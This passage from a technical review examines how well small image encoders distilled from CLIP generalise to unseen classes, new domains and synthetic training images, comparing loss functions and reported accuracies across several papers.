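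MobileCLIP2, the 2025 successor to MobileCLIP, allows a comparison with a teacher. Faghri and colleagues train each student to match the similarities of two ViT-L/14 models trained on DFN-2B. They compute the teachers' embeddings once and store them with a record of how they cropped and altered each image, so that the student trains on the same version. Sun and colleagues had stored embeddings only for unaltered images and found that stronger alterations of the student's images hurt its accuracy. MobileCLIP2 also trains on several machine-written captions for each image.

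| Model | Image-encoder parameters, millions | ImageNet, % | Average under shift, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFN ViT-L/14 (one of the teachers) | 304 | 81.4 | 68.8 |
| DFN ViT-B/16, undistilled | 86 | 76.2 | 62.3 |
| MobileCLIP2-B | 86 | 79.4 | 66.4 |
| MobileCLIP2-S3 | 125 | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| MobileCLIP2-S2 | 36 | 77.2 | 64.7 |
| MobileCLIP2-S0 | 11 | 71.5 | 57.6 |

MobileCLIP2-B closes 63% of the gap between the undistilled ViT-B/16 and this teacher (4.1 of 6.5 points). The baseline is strong because both models were trained on 13 billion examples drawn from the same collection. Some of the gain may come from the machine-written captions. In a smaller experiment with 12.8 million images, these captions alone raised ImageNet accuracy from 49.9% to 54.9%, distillation alone raised it to 59.5%, and the two together raised it to 63.0%.

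MobileCLIP2-S3 matches the teacher's average accuracy under distribution shift with about two-fifths of its image-encoder parameters, and it runs more than four times as fast on a phone. S2 has about an eighth of the teacher's image-encoder parameters and scores four points lower than the teacher, while S0, the smallest model, scores 11 points lower. Gaps on individual test sets can be larger than the average gap, and the second teacher may be more robust than the one in the table. Even so, a moderately compressed student can now be about as robust as one of its teachers if it trains on billions of web images.

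Newer teachers and data have not improved robustness as much as they have improved ImageNet accuracy. MobileCLIP2-B is 2.6 points better than MobileCLIP-B on ImageNet but only 0.8 points better under distribution shift, and the larger models show a similar pattern. Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that their training data favours ImageNet-style classification. Undistilled models also gain less under shift than on ImageNet when they switch to DFN data, so the data probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

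## Students tested on classes they never saw

The experiments so far mainly shifted the style or source of the images. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability*, shifted the classes instead. Their students trained on photographs of some bird species, car models and flower types, then had to recognise others given only their names.

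The teacher was again CLIP ViT-L/14, and the main student was a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million parameters. The student started from random weights, so it could not have learned about the held-out classes beforehand. Like the student in *DIME-FM*, it used the teacher's text encoder, so it could classify images by any class name, including names it never saw in training.

Li and colleagues divided five datasets roughly in half by class: 200 species of bird, 196 models of car, 102 kinds of flower, 101 dishes and 397 types of scene. The sixth, tiered-ImageNet, came with its own split of 351 training classes and 97 test classes. The transfer sets were small, ranging from 2,874 images for cars to 314,108 for tiered-ImageNet, according to the paper's supplementary document. Guessing among the unseen classes would be right about 1.3% of the time on average.

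### Four losses

As before, let uᵢ and ûᵢ be the teacher's and student's embeddings of image i, and vₖ the teacher's embedding of the text for class k, all of length one. The simplest loss aligns the student's images with the class texts:

L_text = −log [ exp(cos(ûᵢ, v_y)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(ûᵢ, vₖ)/τ) ]

Here y is the label, and k runs over the seen classes. This is ordinary training on labels, except that the teacher's text embeddings replace the classifier's output weights. It does not use the teacher's image encoder.

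This loss provides little information about unseen classes. It depends on ûᵢ only through products of the form ûᵢ · (v_y − vₖ). With 51 seen kinds of flower, the differences between class text embeddings span at most 50 of the embedding space's 768 dimensions. The text embeddings for two unseen flowers can differ in directions that the loss does not constrain.

The second loss is feature matching by squared error, which covers every dimension:

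L_sq = ‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖²

The third is a contrastive loss that depends only on relative closeness:

L_con = −log [ exp(−‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−‖ûᵢ − uⱼ‖²/τ) ]

It is low when the student's embedding of an image is closer to the teacher's embedding of that image than to the teacher's embeddings of other images. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign and logarithm, but minimising it in that form would push student and teacher apart.)

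The last loss preserves the teacher's ranking of the text labels:

L_rank = m(xᵢ) · KL( p ‖ q )

The teacher's and student's probabilities, p and q, cover only the 256 class texts closest to the teacher's image embedding and are rescaled to sum to one. If the loss is zero, the student ranks these class texts in the same order as the teacher. The factor m(xᵢ) is 1 if the teacher classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise, as in DAD. Only tiered-ImageNet has more than 256 seen classes, so on the other five datasets the loss amounts to plain distillation on the images that the teacher classifies correctly.

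### Accuracy on seen and unseen classes

The table gives averages over the six datasets. For the last column, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student on five labelled images of each unseen class.

| Accuracy, % | Seen classes | Unseen classes | Unseen classes, after five examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alignment | 65.4 | 12.8 | 30.3 |
| Squared error | 33.2 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Text alignment and squared error | 67.4 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
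| Contrastive | 48.6 | 21.5 | 28.5 |
| Text alignment and contrastive | 67.3 | 19.8 | 38.7 |
| Contrastive and ranking | 56.6 | 22.4 | 32.5 |
| Text alignment, contrastive and ranking | 68.7 | 21.7 | 40.5 |
| The same, with richer class descriptions and captions | 69.4 | 24.1 | 41.5 |
| Teacher, zero-shot | 76.4 | 79.1 | |

(In the rows with the ranking loss, Li and colleagues give the better result of training with and without squared error, which made little difference.)

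The contrastive loss accounts for most of the improvement. Alone, it gives 21.5% on unseen classes. Adding text alignment lowers this to 19.8%, and results fall on five of the six datasets. Text alignment is still useful if the student must also recognise the seen classes, where it adds almost 19 points. The aims of recognising seen and unseen classes conflict somewhat, probably because text alignment pulls every image towards the name of a seen class.

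With text alignment as the undistilled baseline, the best student closes 17% of the gap to the teacher on unseen classes. On flowers, the best student beats the teacher on the seen half of the classes, 83.7% to 74.4%, but scores 18.2% on the unseen half, where the teacher scores 84.1%.

However, these classes were probably not new to CLIP. Li and colleagues note that its training data contained many similar concepts. The teacher's 79.1% therefore doesn't measure how well a model recognises unfamiliar classes, and there is little reason to expect a student to match it without images of those classes. Five labelled examples per class raised the best student's accuracy by 17 points, more than all the changes to the losses and texts combined.

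Fine-tuning the student on a few examples of some new classes did not help it recognize other new classes. Li and colleagues split the unseen flower classes into two halves and fine-tuned the student on five images of each class in one half. Accuracy on that half rose from 25.1% to 62.8%, but accuracy on the other half rose only from 18.0% to 18.2%.

### Closer to the teacher, but less accurate

Li and colleagues measured the average angle between the student's and teacher's embeddings on two of the datasets, and found that students whose embeddings lay closer to the teacher's generalised worse.

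| Loss | Food101: angle | Food101: unseen accuracy, % | SUN397 (scenes): angle | SUN397: unseen accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 28.4° | 17.0 | 34.9° | 11.0 |
| Text alignment and squared error | 39.2° | 19.0 | 49.8° | 15.3 |
| Text alignment, squared error and contrastive | 47.6° | 31.2 | 53.8° | 19.8 |
| Text alignment and contrastive | 69.2° | 30.5 | 68.9° | 18.8 |

Suppose, for example, that the teacher's embeddings of all photographs share a common component of size 0.9, and each also has a component of size 0.436 in a direction unique to that photograph. One student outputs the common direction for every photograph. Its outputs are always 26° from the teacher's, but they can't be used to tell any two images apart. A second student outputs only each image's unique direction. Its outputs are 64° from the teacher's, yet each is closer to the correct teacher embedding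 than to any other. The first student is useless, but its squared error is only 0.20, compared with 1.13 for the second.

The contrastive loss ignores the common component. For vectors of length one,

‖ûᵢ − uⱼ‖² − ‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖² = 2 ûᵢ · (uᵢ − uⱼ)

and anything that uᵢ and uⱼ share cancels in the difference. Zero-shot classification also depends only on which class text is closest, so a component that is the same for every image can't help to tell the classes apart. CLIP's image embeddings do share a component of this kind, since they occupy a region of the space apart from the text embeddings.

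The results show that the angle between student and teacher is a poor way to compare students trained with different losses, but not that a large angle is an advantage in itself. Adding squared error to text alignment and the contrastive loss brought the student about 15 to 22 degrees closer to the teacher and raised accuracy by about a point.

### Measures of preserved structure

Li and colleagues proposed two measures of how well the student preserves the arrangement of the teacher's embeddings. The first is the share of images for which the nearest teacher embedding belongs to the same image:

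M = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ i = argminⱼ ‖ûᵢ − uⱼ‖ ]

On Flower102's training images, the contrastive loss raised the share matched to the correct teacher embedding from 0.030 to 0.305, or from about 93 of the 3,112 images to about 949. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because the loss trains the student to do exactly this matching. On the unseen flowers, the share rose from 0.004 to 0.022, or about 83 of 3,774 images, compared with one expected by chance.

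The second measure finds the images closest to a given image in the student's space and in the teacher's, and counts how many appear in both sets. It is better evidence than the first because the contrastive loss does not train it directly. With ten neighbours, the overlap on Flower102 rose from 27% to 34% for training images and from 8% to 13% for unseen classes.

Both measures improved on unseen classes, but they don't predict the size of the accuracy gain. The share of nearest-teacher matches rose five- to sixfold on both flowers and cars. Accuracy nearly doubled on the flowers, from 6.3% to 12.0%, but hardly changed on the cars, from 18.8% to 19.0%.

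Another measure of how images match text uses the five labels that the teacher places closest to an image, and counts how many of their ten pairs the student puts in the opposite order. A random order would reverse five on average. On the unseen flowers, the student trained with text alignment and squared error reversed 4.73 pairs, and the one trained with all four losses reversed 4.20. The best student therefore learned only a little of how the teacher ranks the labels of unseen classes, although it reversed only 2.17 pairs on training images.

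### Is the student too small?

Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to match the embeddings of CLIP's ResNet-50 by squared error. The angle between the two networks' embeddings was 28.4° on Food101 and 34.4° on SUN397, almost the same as between the ResNet-18 and the much larger ViT-L/14. If the two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, a lack of capacity can't explain this error. This agrees with the optimisation failures that Stanton and colleagues found.

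The two networks compared may not have been quite equal, because CLIP's version of ResNet-50 is larger than the ordinary one. The paper also doesn't specify whether the angles come from training images or new ones. If they come from new images, some of the error could be due to missing data. The result also doesn't show that a ResNet-18 could match ViT-L/14, because the two pairs have different teachers and similar errors can have different causes.

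Other results suggest more directly that the student's capacity is not the main obstacle on unseen classes. The teacher is about equally accurate on the two sets of classes, so the unseen ones are probably not harder. The same ResNet-18 reaches 69% on the classes it trained on and 24% on the others, which suggests that the main cause is the lack of training images for those classes. A larger student, a ViT-B/32 with about eight times as many parameters, scored 8.5% on unseen birds and 15.4% on unseen scenes, while the ResNet-18 scored about 23% on both with the same losses and descriptions. The ViT overfitted badly, with over 90% accuracy on its training images. Li and colleagues still found that the contrastive loss helped the ViT on all three datasets they tried.

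### Richer descriptions of the classes

Up to this point, the text for each class was just its name in a short template. Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a sentence on the appearance and shape of each class and added it to the name. For the lotus, the sentence included details such as large, round leaves and pink, white or yellow petals. Such details can link classes, since a student that has trained on other flowers with round leaves may have learned to place images of round leaves near texts that mention them.

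The descriptions raised average accuracy on unseen classes from 21.7% to 23.6%. Most of the gain came on flowers, scenes and tiered-ImageNet. On cars, accuracy only rose from 19.8% to 20.0%, perhaps because one sentence about shape does little to distinguish similar car models.

Li and colleagues also tried a separate caption for each training image, written by the image-text model OFA. Captions supply many more texts than class names do, so they could in principle constrain the student's embeddings in more directions. But on their own they added only 0.2 points. Many were too general, such as one that described a particular Acura as a white car in a field. In the text embeddings for the unseen flowers, the captions varied in far fewer directions than the ChatGPT descriptions did. Using the captions and descriptions together gave the best result, 24.1%.

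Better distillation may explain only part of these gains. The student also used the new descriptions at test time, and better class texts can improve zero-shot accuracy even with the same image encoder. Training with plain class names and testing with the descriptions would separate the two effects.

When Li and colleagues replaced the fixed text template with eight trainable vectors, accuracy on unseen classes fell from 21.7% to 17.2% because the vectors fitted the seen classes too closely. With five examples of each new class, however, combining trainable vectors with descriptions gave the best accuracy, 42.5%.

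Descriptions also backfired in a robotics test, where the student had to judge which of 26 household objects a robot could grasp from a pile. It had trained on 13 of them. Adding descriptions raised overall accuracy on the other 13 from 76.3% to 83.0%, but the F1 score, which counts only objects that are present, fell from 23.7 to 11.7. The student tended to ignore unfamiliar objects, which raises overall accuracy when most objects are absent. After training on 50 scenes that included the new objects, descriptions improved the F1 score too, from 47.3 to 50.7.

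### Relative and absolute matching in later work

Later studies favour squared error more than Li and colleagues did. In *CLIP-KD*, a small transformer scored 30.6% on ImageNet without distillation, 34.2% with squared error and at most 33.1% with either of two losses based on relative similarity. The paper attributes its methods' success to greater similarity between the student's and teacher's embeddings, nearly the opposite of Li and colleagues' conclusion. Mazurek and colleagues also found squared error to be the strongest single loss, and Popp, Metzen and Hein (2024), in *Zero-Shot Distillation for Image Encoders*, preferred it to contrastive losses for training on synthetic images.

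The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the contrastive losses in these studies compare images with texts, while Li and colleagues' loss compares the student's images with the teacher's images. *CLIP-RD* does include a loss of this kind and a matching one for text. Adding both to a method that already used squared error raised ImageNet accuracy from 41.3% to 42.0%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding the contrastive loss to text alignment and squared error raised accuracy on unseen classes from 15.3% to 20.3%.

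The amount of data may explain much of the difference. The *CLIP-RD* students trained on 9.4 million image-text pairs, about 30 times as many images as the largest of Li and colleagues' transfer sets. With that many images, squared error may bring the student close enough to the teacher to preserve most of the structure anyway. Tuning could also matter. In Mazurek and colleagues' one-block student, raising the weight on squared error from 500 to 5,000 increased ImageNet accuracy from 26.7% to 32.0%. Li and colleagues' student scored only 33.2% on seen classes with squared error alone, so it may have been poorly trained even on those classes. Comparing the two losses on the same data, each with its best weight, would give better evidence than these separate studies.

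### Later results on new classes

Nobody seems to have directly replicated Li and colleagues' main experiment, which trained a small student from scratch, in 2025 or 2026. Some later papers report much higher accuracy on "novel" classes, but under easier conditions. In *PromptKD*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) reached an average of 80.7% over 11 datasets. Their student was a pretrained CLIP ViT-B/16, which already scored 74.2% on these classes. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a small set of added input vectors and an output layer. The student also trained on images of the novel classes, so the classes were novel only in that these images had no labels.

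Cao and Ou (2025), in *AME*, adapted this approach to cases with few training images, because *PromptKD* needs the full training set to do well. They added a loss term that concentrates the image and text embeddings, and report a gain of at least 2.79% over the distillation methods they started from. Algadhi, Alzuhair and colleagues (2026), in *The Professor*, gave the *PromptKD* student a second teacher. The harmonic mean of its accuracy on base and novel classes rose by 0.16 points on a set of common objects and by 5.78 points on satellite images. A second teacher seems to help most when the images are unusual, though the student had also trained on unlabelled satellite images.

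Students trained from scratch on large web collections do much better on the same subjects than Li and colleagues' students did. Mazurek and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on 13.9 million captioned images, without the standard training sets for food, scenes or flowers. It scored 81.1% on food, 70.5% on scenes and 66.1% on flowers, while its teacher scored 88.3%, 70.7% and 79.1%. Li and colleagues' best student scored 35.7%, 24.0% and 18.2% on the unseen halves of the same datasets. Mazurek and colleagues' student is much larger and had a different teacher, but its training images also almost certainly included many of the dishes, places and flowers in the test.

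## Students trained on a few domains and tested on another

In a domain generalisation test, the student trains on labelled images from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and is then tested on the same classes in a domain left out of that training, such as sketches. Researchers usually hold out each domain in turn and average the scores. The student trains on more styles than one distilled on ImageNet, but often on only about 10,000 images.

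Most of this work uses five datasets:

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 5 | 10,729 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clipart, product pictures, ordinary photographs | 65 | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Clipart, infographics, paintings, doodles, photographs, sketches | 345 | 586,575 |

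Researchers usually follow the DomainBed protocol, tuning their methods only on held-out images from the training domains. The students normally start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so the "unseen" domain sometimes resembles images used in pretraining. For example, an ordinary ViT-B trained on PACS without its photographs still scores 99.2% on them.

### Plain distillation on small datasets

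*Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Improving Domain Generalization in Image Classification* (Addepalli, Asokan and colleagues, 2023) distilled CLIP ViT-B/16 into four students, using both labels and soft targets. The table gives averages over the five datasets. The last column shows the paper's own method, VL2V-ADiP, which also uses CLIP's text embeddings.

| Student | Training domains: labels only | Training domains: plain distillation | Unseen domain: labels only | Unseen domain: plain distillation | Unseen domain: VL2V-ADiP |
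|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ViT-S/16 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 68.1 | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 66.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 |

Addepalli and colleagues conclude that plain distillation improves accuracy on the training domains but barely improves it on the unseen one. Their results on the unseen domain support this for all four students, but the improvement on the training domains is clear only for ViT-S/16.

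Results on individual domains can differ from the averages. With sketches held out of PACS, ViT-B scored 81.9% when trained on labels, 86.0% with plain distillation and 88.7% with VL2V-ADiP. Zero-shot CLIP scores 88.1% on sketches, according to *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble* (2025), so plain distillation closed about two-thirds of the gap between label training and CLIP in this case. Each ViT-B score comes from a single training run.

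Without distillation, the ViT-B student averages 72.0% over the five datasets. The zero-shot teacher averages 70.6%, so on average there is no gap for distillation to close. The teacher scores lower mainly because it recognises only 34% of the animals in Terra Incognita. ResNet-50 on OfficeHome is a better test because the teacher is ahead there, with 82.4% against 70.9% for the student trained on labels without distillation. Plain distillation closed none of this gap, and VL2V-ADiP closed 31% of it.

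All the students in the table also used SWAD, which averages a network's weights over a stretch of training. SWAD alone raised the labels-only ViT-B from 67.0% to 72.0%, a larger gain than VL2V-ADiP then added.

### The case for text embeddings

Addepalli and colleagues tested which part of CLIP was robust by keeping its image encoder and changing what they compared each test image with. They used the usual class texts, then tried embeddings of labelled images from either the training domains or the target domain. They ran this test on every dataset except DomainNet.

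| Test image compared with | Average, % | Terra Incognita | Mean of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, "a photo of a [class]" | 73.7 | 34.2 | 86.8 |
| Text naming each training domain, averaged | 74.4 | 35.6 | 87.4 |
| Average image of each class, training domains | 58.2 | 34.0 | 66.2 |
| Average image of each class, target domain | 69.8 | 38.7 | 80.2 |
| Ten nearest images per class, training domains | 71.1 | 39.3 | 81.7 |
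| Ten nearest images per class, target domain | 89.1 | 85.4 | 90.4 |

Only labelled images from the target domain outperformed the text embeddings, and a domain generalisation test does not allow their use. Addepalli and colleagues therefore chose to transfer the teacher's text embeddings. They attribute the result to CLIP's training, in which captions mention colour, pose and setting, so the image encoder has to preserve such details. A generic text such as "a photo of a cat" omits these details, so its embedding represents only what cats have in common.

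The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Averaging image embeddings is crude, and it does worse than text even when the images come from the target domain. Using the ten nearest images from the training domains instead closes 13 points of the 15.5-point gap between image averages and text. Terra Incognita also contributes a lot to the 89.1%, probably because pictures from one camera share a background and often show the same animal. On the other three datasets, target-domain images beat text by only 3.5 points.

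A larger problem with the inference is that every row relies on CLIP's image encoder to place the test image correctly, even if it is a sketch. A student that uses the text embeddings still has to learn to place sketches near them, and the experiment doesn't test whether it can.

### Align, distill, predict

VL2V-ADiP (Vision-Language to Vision: Align, Distill, Predict) trains the student on both kinds of embedding. As before, uᵢ and ûᵢ are the teacher's and student's embeddings of image i, and v_y is the text embedding of its class. The loss is

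L = −(1/2n) Σᵢ [ cos(ûᵢ, v_y) + cos(ûᵢ, uᵢ) ]

The method has three stages:

1. **Align.** Freeze the pretrained student and train only a linear layer that projects its features into CLIP's embedding space.
2. **Distill.** Freeze the linear layer and train the rest of the student with the same loss.
3. **Predict.** Classify each image by the class text closest to its projected embedding, with no further training.

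The first stage protects the features the student learned from ImageNet. Without it, misleading gradients from an untrained projection would overwrite them. When Addepalli and colleagues merged the first two stages, ViT-B's average on the four smaller datasets fell from 79.5% to 73.2%.

For unit vectors, the bracket in the loss equals ûᵢ · (v_y + uᵢ), which is largest when ûᵢ points halfway between the text embedding and the teacher's image embedding. This target can correct the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher's embedding of a coyote image has similarity 0.25 to the text "coyote" and 0.30 to "bobcat", so the teacher picks bobcat, and the two texts have similarity 0.80 to each other. The dot product of v_y + uᵢ with the text embedding is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for coyote and 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10 for bobcat, so a student that reaches the target picks coyote. This helps explain how the student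 can reach 55.4% on Terra Incognita with a teacher that scores 34%.

In three runs with different seeds, ViT-B averaged 75.4% accuracy with VL2V-ADiP and 71.5% with labels alone. The standard deviations were about half a point, so the gain is not due to chance. The gain tended to be largest where the domain shift was large, as with clipart and cartoons. Smaller students gained less, and ResNet-50 fell from 88.1% to 86.7% on PACS.

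A variant called VL2V-SD applies the same loss to CLIP's own image encoder, with the original encoder as the teacher. It raised the average from 70.6% to 77.7%, but more than two-thirds of that gain came from Terra Incognita. MIRO, a method that keeps a network's features close to their pretrained values and uses no text, reached 76.7%.

### RISE

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Sentence Speaks a Thousand Images*, had already used text to supervise a student, in a method called RISE. It keeps the label and soft-target terms of plain distillation and adds two more:

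L_abs = 1 − cos(ûᵢ, v̄_y)

L_rel = Σ_d [ cos(ûᵢ, v_{d,y}) − cos(v̄_y, v_{d,y}) ]²

Here v̄_y is the average embedding of 80 texts about the class, such as "a photo of my dog" and "a tattoo of the dog", and v_{d,y} is the embedding of a text that names a training domain, such as "a cartoon of a dog". The first term pulls the student's embedding towards v̄_y. The second pushes it to be as similar to each domain's text as v̄_y is. Any student that makes the first term zero also makes the second zero, so the second can only help training reach that point.

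ResNet-50 averaged 69.5% across four datasets when trained with labels. With the same teacher, plain distillation raised the average to 72.5% and RISE raised it to 73.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from plain distillation, which barely helped in Addepalli and colleagues' experiments. Plain distillation closed 18% of the gap to the teacher on OfficeHome and 26% on PACS, while RISE closed 28% and 36%.

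Several differences between the studies could explain their disagreement about plain distillation. Huang and colleagues took their labels-only scores from earlier work, so the training recipes may differ, and they fine-tuned the teacher for Terra Incognita. The temperature may matter more. Addepalli and colleagues' printed formula converts cosine similarities to probabilities without dividing by CLIP's τ of about 0.01, and the lowest temperature they tried was 0.1. For example, if an OfficeHome image has similarity 0.30 to the right class and 0.20 to each of the other 64, the right class gets a probability of only 4% at a temperature of 0.1. If their code follows the formula, the soft targets were almost flat, so the student could learn very little from them.

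Huang and colleagues also compared text and image embeddings as targets for the first extra term. On PACS, plain distillation scored 88.4%. Adding image embeddings left the score unchanged, and adding text embeddings raised it to 89.0%. With a single template instead of the 80, the score with text embeddings was 88.5%, so nearly all of this small gain came from averaging many descriptions.

### Meaning or a fixed target?

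A text target depends only on the label, as in the text alignment loss used on unseen classes, so every dog image in PACS has the same target vector, whether it is a photograph or a cartoon. The fixed output weights could help for a reason unrelated to language, because a classifier that cannot adjust to a few thousand training images is less likely to overfit them.

One result from Addepalli and colleagues fits this explanation. When they retrained the output weights after distillation, accuracy rose slightly on the training domains but fell from 79.5% to about 77% on the unseen domain. Unseen-domain accuracy was nearly the same whether the retraining began from the text embeddings (77.2%) or from random weights (77.3%). But distillation had already trained the student's features against the text embeddings, so this doesn't show that random vectors would have worked from the start.

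Another result fits neither explanation well. With the text term alone, ViT-B averaged 75.2% on the four smaller datasets, slightly below the 76.0% from ordinary training on labels. With the image term alone, it averaged 70.0%, but that version used no labels. Only the combination clearly beat ordinary training, at 79.5%. The quality of the teacher also mattered, since the student scored only 76.7% with DeCLIP, a CLIP-style teacher trained on 15 million image-text pairs. If the whole benefit came from having a fixed classifier, the teacher should matter much less.

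The most direct test comes from Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, who replaced the text embeddings with random vectors. Their own method discards CLIP's image encoder as a teacher. It combines a contrastive loss on the class vectors with a term that aligns each class's average embedding with its vector, and another that concentrates the class:

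L_comp = −(1/K) Σₖ ‖z̄ₖ‖

where z̄ₖ is the average embedding of class k in a batch that contains K classes. Two embeddings of length one that are 60° apart have an average of length 0.87, and identical ones have an average of length 1. The term therefore pulls photographs and cartoons of the same class together. These are the results for ResNet-50 on unseen domains:

| Class vectors | OfficeHome, contrastive loss only | OfficeHome, full loss | PACS, full loss | DomainNet, full loss |
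|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, trainable | 71.4 | 75.2 | 83.4 | |
| Random, fixed | 73.4 | 76.6 | 95.5 | 36.4 |
| CLIP text, trainable | 74.6 | 77.2 | 95.2 | |
| CLIP text, fixed | 73.4 | 79.0 | 96.9 | 58.3 |

On OfficeHome, fixed random vectors do as well as CLIP's text embeddings under the contrastive loss and come within 2.4 points of them under the full loss. They also beat the 74.4% that Lyou and colleagues list for Addepalli and colleagues' method. So with 65 classes or fewer, most of the benefit doesn't depend on the vectors having any meaning.

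On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, the meaning in the class embeddings matters a great deal. Random vectors score 36.4%, below the 41.2% from training a classifier on frozen ImageNet features. One likely reason is that random vectors are all about equally far apart, while text embeddings place a bus near a truck. With hundreds of classes to separate, an arrangement that roughly follows how things look may be easier for a network to learn. Text embeddings also need the concentration term, without which they score only 37.3%.

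Text vectors do not have to come from CLIP to be useful. Using vectors from MiniLM and MPNet, two language models trained without images, gave scores of 79.1% and 78.7% on OfficeHome, compared with 79.0% for CLIP's text vectors. The benefit of the MiniLM and MPNet vectors therefore cannot come from CLIP's training on sketches and paintings.

Lyou and colleagues find that text embeddings contain almost no information about an image's domain, while image embeddings contain a lot. This agrees with Addepalli and colleagues' diagnosis, but a random vector assigned to each class contains no information about the domain either.

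Adding the teacher's image embeddings improved VL2V-ADiP but steadily lowered accuracy in Lyou and colleagues' method. The concentration term may be responsible, because it pushes all images of a class towards one point while the teacher's embeddings keep them apart. Some of the detail in the image embeddings is still useful. On OfficeHome, the text-only model was wrong on 7.1% of images that VL2V-ADiP got right, often ambiguous objects such as an oven that it took for a printer. The reverse happened on 13.4%.

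The comparisons within Lyou and colleagues' paper are more reliable than its absolute scores, which are surprisingly high. Their method, which starts from CLIP's image encoder, reaches 93.2% on OfficeHome and 75.8% on DomainNet. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) got only 86.2% and 70.4%, even though their model had also trained on the target domain. The two groups used different CLIP weights, but training on the target domain should raise scores, so Lyou and colleagues' higher results need replication.

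In *Deep Neural Network Models Trained With A Fixed Random Classifier Transfer Better*, Tiomoko Ali, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested a fixed classifier that used no text. They pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with evenly spaced random output weights, then fine-tuned it on other datasets. Accuracy rose from 40.5% to 48.3% on pets and from 38.1% to 60.3% on flowers, but fell slightly on house numbers. This is weaker evidence, because the networks trained on the new datasets before the test, and 40.5% on pets is far below what a fine-tuned ResNet-50 normally achieves.

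### What pretraining had already learned

Teterwak and colleagues retested VL2V-SD to separate its gains from CLIP's existing knowledge. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between each test image and the text for its class. They removed images with extreme scores, which were often mislabelled or had the class name written in the picture, then called those above 0.21 well aligned and the rest poorly aligned.

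| Accuracy, % | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on labels | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MIRO (no text) | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| VL2V-SD | 81.6 | 53.7 |
| Trained on the target domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 |

VL2V-SD closes 53% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the target-trained model on well-aligned images, but only 23% on the others. MIRO does almost as well without text. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving what CLIP's image encoder learned in pretraining. A small student pretrained on ImageNet starts without that knowledge, so these results apply to it only indirectly.

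Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models only on photographs and their captions. These models lacked much of CLIP's advantage on renditions, which also makes it unlikely that the robustness comes from the text.

*SemAlign* (2026) still treats text embeddings as the robust part of CLIP. It averages them over many templates to build what it calls domain-invariant class prototypes, then pushes the prototypes of similar classes towards right angles with each other. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also roughly at right angles.

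A simple control would test the idea in VL2V-ADiP itself by shuffling the text embeddings among the classes, so that "dog" gets the vector for "guitar", and leaving the image term unchanged. The vectors would keep their exact geometry but no longer match the meanings of their classes. If accuracy on the unseen domain held up, the text would be serving only as a fixed target.

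## Synthetic images and planted shortcuts

When no images of the target classes are available, a text-to-image model can generate a transfer set from the class names. Popp and colleagues did this in 2024 to build small replacements for CLIP's image encoder. They also planted shortcuts in the training images to test whether students would learn cues that the teacher ignores.

Their teacher was a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The main student, a TinyViT, mixes convolutions with transformer layers and has 11 million parameters, about an eighth as many as the teacher's image encoder. It used the teacher's text encoder unchanged. The student first went once through about 110 million web images, then 96 times through a small set of generated images. The loss at both stages was feature matching:

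L = Σᵢ ‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖

where uᵢ and ûᵢ are again the teacher's and student's embeddings of image i. (This is the distance itself, where Li and colleagues used its square. Both are zero for the same student.)

The four target datasets covered 37 breeds of cat and dog, 102 kinds of flower, 196 car models and 101 dishes. The student trained on no real images from these datasets, although the web images must have included plenty of cats, cars and food.

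### Varying the prompts

When a prompt contains little more than a breed name, the generator mostly draws the animal's face from the front. Popp and colleagues therefore asked a language model, Llama 2, for 15 options for each of several aspects of the picture, which for pets were the location, the animal's position, the time of day and the camera angle. Each prompt combines the class name with one option per aspect, such as a Persian cat lying on a blanket in a garden in the early afternoon, seen from above.

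Four aspects with 15 options each allow 15⁴ = 50,625 prompts per class. To avoid generating them all, the group used combinatorial testing, which covers the options systematically with far fewer combinations. This left 265 images per class, not many more than the 225 needed for every pair of options to occur together once. Food had 30 options per aspect and 1,011 images per class.

### Accuracy on real images

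For comparison, Popp and colleagues also fine-tuned the student with CLIP's contrastive loss, pairing each image with a text that names its class. This loss does not use the teacher's image encoder.

| Accuracy on real test images, % | Pets | Flowers | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 89.7 | 72.9 | 85.4 | 82.9 |
| Student after web images only | 71.4 | 39.9 | 45.0 | 52.9 |
| Then generated images, feature matching | 87.5 | 68.3 | 81.9 | 71.9 |
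| Then generated images, text loss | 66.7 | 39.1 | 64.2 | 28.0 |
| Then real images, feature matching | 88.7 | 68.4 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| Then real images, text loss | 88.0 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 89.1 |

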